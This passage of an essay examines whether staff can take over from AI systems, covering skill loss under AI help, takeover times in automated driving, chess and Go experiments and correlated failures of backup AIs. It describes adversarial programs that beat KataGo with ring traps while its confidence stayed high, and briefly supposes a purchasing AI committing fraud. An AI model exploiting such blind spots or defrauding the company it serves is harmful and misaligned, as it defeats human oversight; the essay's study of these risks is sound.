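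All three groups got faster with practice. From the first phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between no AI and cheap help was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than most researchers accept, and the groups did not differ in accuracy at the end. The analysis included only 124 people, and about 40 per cent of those who could ask for help never did.

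Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each person's underlying ability had changed. The change was related to the share of time people spent thinking before asking for help, but not to how often they asked. One extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers at the end. The researchers had not assigned people to think for longer, so those who did may already have been more interested in the puzzles.

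When the researchers predicted people's final results from their results in the middle phase, the predictions were too high for those who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who judges staff by their results with AI could likewise overestimate how prepared they are to take over from it.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found no such loss on average. Their participants played endgames of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. In the first endgame, 111 people could talk to GPT-5.5, which knew the best next move, while 100 others played alone. The AI group finished with about 27 discs out of 64 and the others with about 22. Everyone then played two similar endgames alone. The AI group averaged 0.25 discs more than the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval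 from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more, so the researchers could not detect any lasting gain or loss.

The averages hid differences in how people used the AI. People who more often told the AI what they were thinking did better later without it, while those who more often asked it for a move did better with it and worse without it. Those who explained their thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages finished the later games with 1.78 more discs than people who had never had the AI. Again, people chose how to talk to the AI, so the way they talked may not have caused the difference. In an earlier study of Connect Four, the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for initial ability, but they note that people who think aloud may just pay more attention to the board.

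The former AI users also rated their own success in the later games higher than the others rated theirs, though they played no better. An operator with the same false confidence might agree to run a plant by hand and find out only later that they could not.

The form of the help may also matter. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or directed their attention. For a plant controller, the first kind of help might be an instruction to open a valve, and the second a warning that the next decision is important. A warning seems more likely to keep controllers in practice because they have to find the solution themselves, but it would be dangerous if they often found the wrong one.

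### After years of working with AI

Short experiments can't show what happens to people who have used AI for years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied such a group, 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can join the site and practise there with AI. Some users also reach the finals of contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person, including the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams of three.

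Yao distinguishes between using AI instead of practising and using it to practise better. Both can produce the same working program, but only the second should make someone a better programmer. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in programmers' practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure.

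Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, those whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved less. A difference of one standard deviation went with a rating gain smaller by about 18 points, which is 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had reached the finals. ICPC contestants who started competing after the first AI coding tools appeared were on slightly higher-scoring teams if their practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern. A shift larger by one standard deviation went with about 0.16 more solved problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

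Yao suggests that people who rely on AI instead of practising rarely get through qualifying rounds without it. Finalists have mostly used AI to learn, so among them more AI use goes with better results. This fits the Go findings, where the ban on engines means players can win only with what they have learned.

However, the evidence for this is fragile. Practice patterns did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and they changed most on problems that AI handled poorly, so they may reflect something other than AI use. The result for recent ICPC contestants is based on only 67 people. When Yao included less active users, AI-like practice was associated with smaller rating gains among finalists too.

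Yao also points out that the ban might make people practise because they know they will have to perform without AI, or it might only reveal who has practised. His data can't separate these effects, and he writes that "what a gate restores is the signal, not the skill." A company that tests its staff without AI once a year would at least find out who could take over. To learn whether the tests also make people practise, it could announce them in advance to a randomly chosen half of its teams and then test everyone.

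Perhaps the most worrying evidence comes from medicine, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. The study examined colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. After clinics introduced an AI that helps spot these growths, doctors working without it found a growth in 22.4 per cent of procedures, down from 28.4 per cent before.

These were experienced doctors doing real work with serious consequences, and they did worse at a task they had already mastered. But the study was observational, and Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational. The patients or the doctors' workload might have changed between the two periods. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully but not the ability, in which case they might recover quickly once they stopped using it.

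A study of a call centre by Brynjolfsson and colleagues points the other way. Yao reports that when the centre's AI assistant broke down, staff who had been using it still handled customers' messages faster than they had before they got it. Part of the gain may come from experience they would have had anyway. But the staff still answered customers themselves, with the AI suggesting what to write, so they could learn from its suggestions as they worked. People who only watch an AI do the work have less chance to learn from it.

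### Who would still know how to do the work?

Even if staff need regular practice without AI, it may reduce output only slightly. Suppose a department works without its AI on one day in 20 and produces 60 per cent as much on those days. It loses 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent, of its output. That loss may be worth accepting to have staff who can take over, as long as mistakes on those days do little damage. But the company would have to stop staff from saving difficult orders until the AI returns the next morning, or they would practise only on the easy ones.

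Practice of this kind would maintain skills that staff already have, but new employees who have always worked with AI may never have developed them. Autor and colleagues found this difference in an experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao summarises. Lawyers who could use AI for three months wrote better drafts with it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than a comparison group that had not had access to it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Perhaps some had learned from the AI while others had let it do their work.

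If experience helps people learn from AI, the first generation to take over from it may be the best prepared. For example, purchasing staff who placed orders before the AI arrived know what a good supplier looks like and can recognise when the AI has found a better one. Their successors will have nothing to compare the AI's choices with. A company could therefore look well prepared for years because its veterans pass every test of working without AI, then lose its ability to take over when they retire.

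Surgery has already had a similar problem without generative AI. Yao describes Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which the expert surgeon could control the procedure from a console. Trainees were needed less and took less part, so the approved ways of learning to operate stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to learn. Hospitals had reason to worry because they would need new surgeons, but a company that expects AI to do its purchasing indefinitely may see no reason to train new buyers.

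## When does the takeover come, and what time and help do people have?

Staff who regularly practise working without their AI may still find a real takeover harder than practice, because AI systems don't fail at random moments. A takeover can come by chance, as when a coin flip gave the weak chess program Maia the next move. It can also come at a moment somebody chose, or because the AI has failed or lost people's trust. The situation people take over depends partly on which of these happened.

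### Failure picks out the hard cases

Suppose conditions at the chemical plant are ordinary for 95 per cent of the hours in a year and difficult for the other 5 per cent, perhaps because the raw material is impure. The controller has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any ordinary hour and a 5 per cent chance in a difficult one. If the company picks hours at random for its operators to run the plant, 5 per cent of those hours will be difficult. If it calls the operators only when the controller fails, the share of difficult hours is

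(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.72

Suppose also that the operators can cope with 90 per cent of ordinary hours and half of the difficult ones. They would succeed in 88 per cent of handovers at random times but only 61 per cent of those that follow a failure. A company that tested its staff at random times would therefore overestimate how well they would cope after a failure. It would learn more from drills that start from the states in which the controller came closest to failing.

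Drivers of partly automated cars already have to take over mostly in hard cases, and seldom on a clear, empty road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that drivers have to take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, for instance because the lane markings have disappeared.

Some failures are unrelated to the state of the work. A power cut can stop a controller at any time, and the US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models, did not depend on what customers were doing with them. For interruptions like these, results from handovers at random moments are a better guide.

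When people take over because they distrust the AI, they may inherit an ordinary state or a strange one, depending on what caused the distrust. If directors switch off their purchasing AI because a similar one misbehaved at another company, the state they inherit will probably be ordinary. It will probably be strange if they switched the AI off because they found strange contracts, and there may be more that they haven't found.

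### Dangers that people can see

The calculation for the plant assumes that people and the controller find the same conditions difficult. Go provides an exception. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program won 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play far better than any person.

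The program isn't good at Go. A novice on the team beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The program beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which the program then surrounds and captures. A person would usually see the threat and save the stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that amateurs easily learn to recognise these rings.

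When an AI is much stronger than a person, overruling it usually makes the decision worse, as Ciancarini and Pareschi argue, but the person may sometimes be the better judge. In a position with a threatened ring, even an amateur may judge the danger better than KataGo does. Researchers could have amateurs take over from KataGo at various points before the ring is captured to see how late a person can still rescue the game.

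These positions seem to be rare in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a program trained against KataGo. But a purchasing AI deals with suppliers who could profit from looking for its weaknesses.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave very little warning. For most of a typical lost game the estimate was above 99 per cent, and it often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's summary, reports that in some games the estimate stayed high many moves after the position could no longer be saved.

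A company that relies on its AI to call for help when the AI's confidence drops may be warned too late. If KataGo's users had agreed to take over whenever its win probability fell below 50 per cent, they would often have arrived with one move left. The company also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence, such as a fixed temperature limit or an operator with the authority to step in.

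### Can anyone choose the right moment?

If people can sometimes do better than a stronger AI, a company could in principle let the AI do most of the work and bring in a person only when the person would do better. Chess players seem to have done something similar for a while. Shoresh and Loewenstein recount that people working with engines won eight "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, although engines alone were already stronger than any person. The winners said it was important to know where their engine was better than they were and where it was worse.

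To study this choice, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Leela with a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900. Both chose their moves without searching ahead. When they disagreed, a separate "manager" chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish with each manager.

The first tests used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia.

| How the team chose its moves | Average score per game |
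|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Stockfish as manager, with the shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result with deeper search | 0.50 |
| Manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| "Oracle" that could simulate both players and the opponent | 0.80 |

A manager that chose at random had a score between Leela's and Maia's. Stockfish did better as manager, but searching more deeply hardly improved its score, even though its deepest version would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent by playing every move itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a very strong manager overestimates the players who have to continue. Leela judged moves in the same way when it left its weak partner in positions that suited Leela but not the partner.

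The trained manager had much less chess knowledge. It was given the position but not the two proposed moves, and learned from the results which player to trust in which kind of position. It achieved about 36 per cent of the oracle's improvement over Maia. For a company, this suggests that whoever decides when people should take over needs to know those people's strengths and weaknesses, and that technical expertise alone won't be enough.

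The researchers then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. In the least unequal team, Stockfish and a trained manager could both still improve on Leela alone. In the other two, only the oracle could. So a much weaker player could still contribute, but only in a few important decisions, and no realistic manager could find them.

A simple rule would probably not find them either. In the evenly matched team, Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which the trained manager preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela. Features such as the number of legal moves and how freely the king could move each differed only slightly between the two groups. When the researchers trained a manager that could only add up such features with fixed weights, it chose the same player every time. An instruction such as "take over when more than three alarms are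 on" may work no better.

No people took part in these experiments. The managers chose who should play one move, not who should finish the game, and they were trying to get the best result from two working players. Directors who want to switch off an AI have a different and perhaps easier choice, because they only need to find a moment when their staff can cope.

Suppose the purchasing AI has run stocks down to four days' supply, but a large delivery is due in a week and would raise the chance of a successful takeover from 60 to 80 per cent. If a failed takeover costs £1 million, waiting reduces the expected cost by £200,000. But if the AI could do £5 million of damage during that week, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage is below 4 per cent. Directors can therefore wait for the delivery if they merely find the AI disappointing, but probably not if they suspect it of fraud.

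### Thinking while the process keeps running

A chess clock gives each player a separate allowance of time. While one player thinks, the other player can't move and their clock is stopped. A person who takes over from an engine may run out of time, but the position won't get worse while they think.

A reactor keeps changing while its operator decides what to do. If its temperature is 30 degrees below the danger point and rising by two degrees a minute, the operator has 15 minutes to act. If the operator spends ten of them reading logs, only ten degrees of margin remain, and a gentle correction that would have worked at the start may now be too slow. So the value of thinking longer depends on how fast the process moves as well as how hard the problem is.

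Researchers have measured takeover times more thoroughly in cars than almost anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They counted takeover time from an alert, or from the event that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

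Much of this variation came from the conditions. Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with an alert than without one, and in a few studies a sound or vibration made them about 1.4 seconds faster than a purely visual alert. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over.

Drivers also took longer when they had more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. So these figures partly reflect how quickly drivers needed to act, not just how quickly they could.

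*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving and with moderately more crashes. This may be because dangerous situations both force people to hurry and cause crashes. The two reviews' findings differ on some of the conditions linked to takeover speed. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones in traffic, while the review of 51 studies associated urgent alerts with slower takeovers and heavy traffic with faster ones.

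Almost all the experiments in the larger review used simulators, and only five used real cars. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that average times don't show the drivers who took much longer, and that collisions are outliers. Planning a plant around its average operator could be the same mistake, since the slowest response on a night shift may be the one that matters.

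These takeover times are not a sound basis for estimating how long an organisation needs. The drivers already knew how to drive, could see the road, had the controls in front of them and didn't need anyone's permission. The measurement also ended with their first action, not when they had the car safely under control. Purchasing staff who take over from a general AI may first have to find out which orders are outstanding, get access to the accounts, agree on who makes decisions and hire more people.

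Comparing the time people need with the time they have is more useful. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that considered at least seven seconds necessary for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. A company that needs ten weeks to find new suppliers but has only four days' stock is much worse off, because it needs more than 17 times as long as it has. It could improve this ratio by holding more stock or keeping some of its old suppliers, but its staff can't make up the difference by reacting faster.

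Clear alerts and earlier practice would probably speed up takeovers in organisations such as plants, as they did for drivers, but the driving results don't show by how much. The drivers' second takeover often came in the same session as the first, so they may have been expecting it. An operator who last practised a year ago would not have that advantage.

### Five professionals and a study board

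A tournament player has to decide alone, but an operator can usually ask a colleague. One game at the 2017 event in Wuzhen tested how much this helps against a superhuman engine. Five of China's best professionals, Zhou Ruiyang, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing, played together against AlphaGo. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) reports that they had their own board for trying out and discussing moves.

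The five players still lost, resigning after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* says that even together they never had a real chance. It also suggests that playing five against one put more pressure on them, but the American Go Association describes them as light-hearted.

We can't tell from one game whether the discussion helped. Suppose AlphaGo was 1,000 Elo points stronger than the best of the five, and working together made them 200 points stronger than he was. That would be a large improvement, but it would have raised their expected score only from about 0.003 to 0.01 by the Elo formula, so they would almost certainly have lost either way.

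Staff who take over from an AI also need only keep a reactor cool or a factory supplied, not beat the AI. Five people may manage this easily even if the AI did it better. They can divide the work too, with one operator watching the temperature while another inspects the cooling pipe and a third phones the engineer who installed the controller. The Team Go players couldn't divide their work this way because they had only one decision to make at a time.

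Colleagues help most when they make different mistakes. If five people are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time. In an unfamiliar state where most experts make the same natural mistake, a vote could be less reliable than asking one of them.

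Discussion can be better than voting if the person with the right answer can prove it. In the experiment with the smothered mate, fewer than one master in five found the shorter checkmate, but any who did could have shown it to the others in seconds. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a study by Amir and colleagues in which teams voted down correct solutions that were hard to verify. An operator who suspects a blocked pipe may be able to prove it with a thermometer, but a buyer who suspects that a supplier is about to fail may have no proof, and four confident colleagues could easily overrule the buyer.

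### Taking over with another AI's help

After switching off one AI, people may still be able to use another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best overall evidence on people working with AI. It combines the results of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

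On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When they classified pictures of birds in the same set-up, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

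When people take over from an AI, the most relevant comparison is with people working alone, because the AI that used to do the work is gone. By that standard, help from a second AI is valuable. It raised the score of people judging hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, to 69 per cent, although the AI alone would have scored 73. Accepting the lower score to keep people in charge may be worthwhile if a company doesn't trust the second AI enough to give it the job.

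The suggested explanation is less reassuring for staff who have done little of the work themselves for years. Their judgement may have weakened, and with it their ability to notice when the second AI is wrong. The company can't count on the AI's explanations to solve this, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

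Dividing the work between people and AI might help more. In over 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their combined result was slightly positive but far from statistically significant. After a takeover, a second AI might search the old contracts for unfinished orders while people negotiate with suppliers, so that nobody has to decide case by case whose judgement to follow.

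The experiments mostly involved choosing among fixed options, and all of them predate today's much stronger AI systems. A second AI is now more likely to be better than the people it helps, so people working with it are also more likely to do worse than it would alone. The analysis also left out tasks that people or the AI could not do alone, which may make up much of a general AI's work.

### When a second AI has the same fault

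A second AI is a poor safeguard if it fails in the same situations as the first. Suppose each of two AIs misses a certain kind of danger once in 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000. But if half of each AI's mistakes come from a shared fault, both will miss it about once in 200, or 50 times as often.

Other Go engines shared KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues trained their program only against KataGo, so its exact moves suited that engine. Used unchanged against two other superhuman engines, it still won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People who had learned the trick could adapt it, and they beat both of those engines as well as FineArt and Sai.

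Different teams had built these engines, so buying a second AI from another company doesn't guarantee independence, and a different internal design may not either. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the resulting engine lost to the same kind of attack. They think the most likely remaining cause is that all these engines learned by playing against themselves. An engine that plays only itself is unlikely to discover a blind spot, because its opponent has the same one.

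A newer version of the same AI may not be safer. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and it then defended well against the original attack. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat the improved versions with variations on the same idea. These variations look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against.

If the same pattern holds outside Go, a company should ask how a second AI learned its task before relying on it as a backup. Two controllers trained in the same simulator may share any mistake in that simulator, such as a wrong assumption about how fast deposits build up in a pipe. Two language models trained on much the same text may misread the same contract. The second AI could also repeat the first one's mistakes if it reads the same faulty sensor or relies on records the first one wrote.

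The company can test for some of this by giving the second AI the situations where the first one failed. It should also test variations of those situations, because the Leela Zero result shows that a system can pass the exact case and still have the underlying fault.

A much simpler safeguard may be more independent than another advanced AI. Before discovering the ring attack, Wang and colleagues found a way to trick KataGo, when it played without search, into ending the game too early. They added one fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A valve that cuts a reactor's feed at a set temperature, whatever the controller calculates, would give similar protection. But fixed rules cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and the rule about passing did not stop the ring attack.
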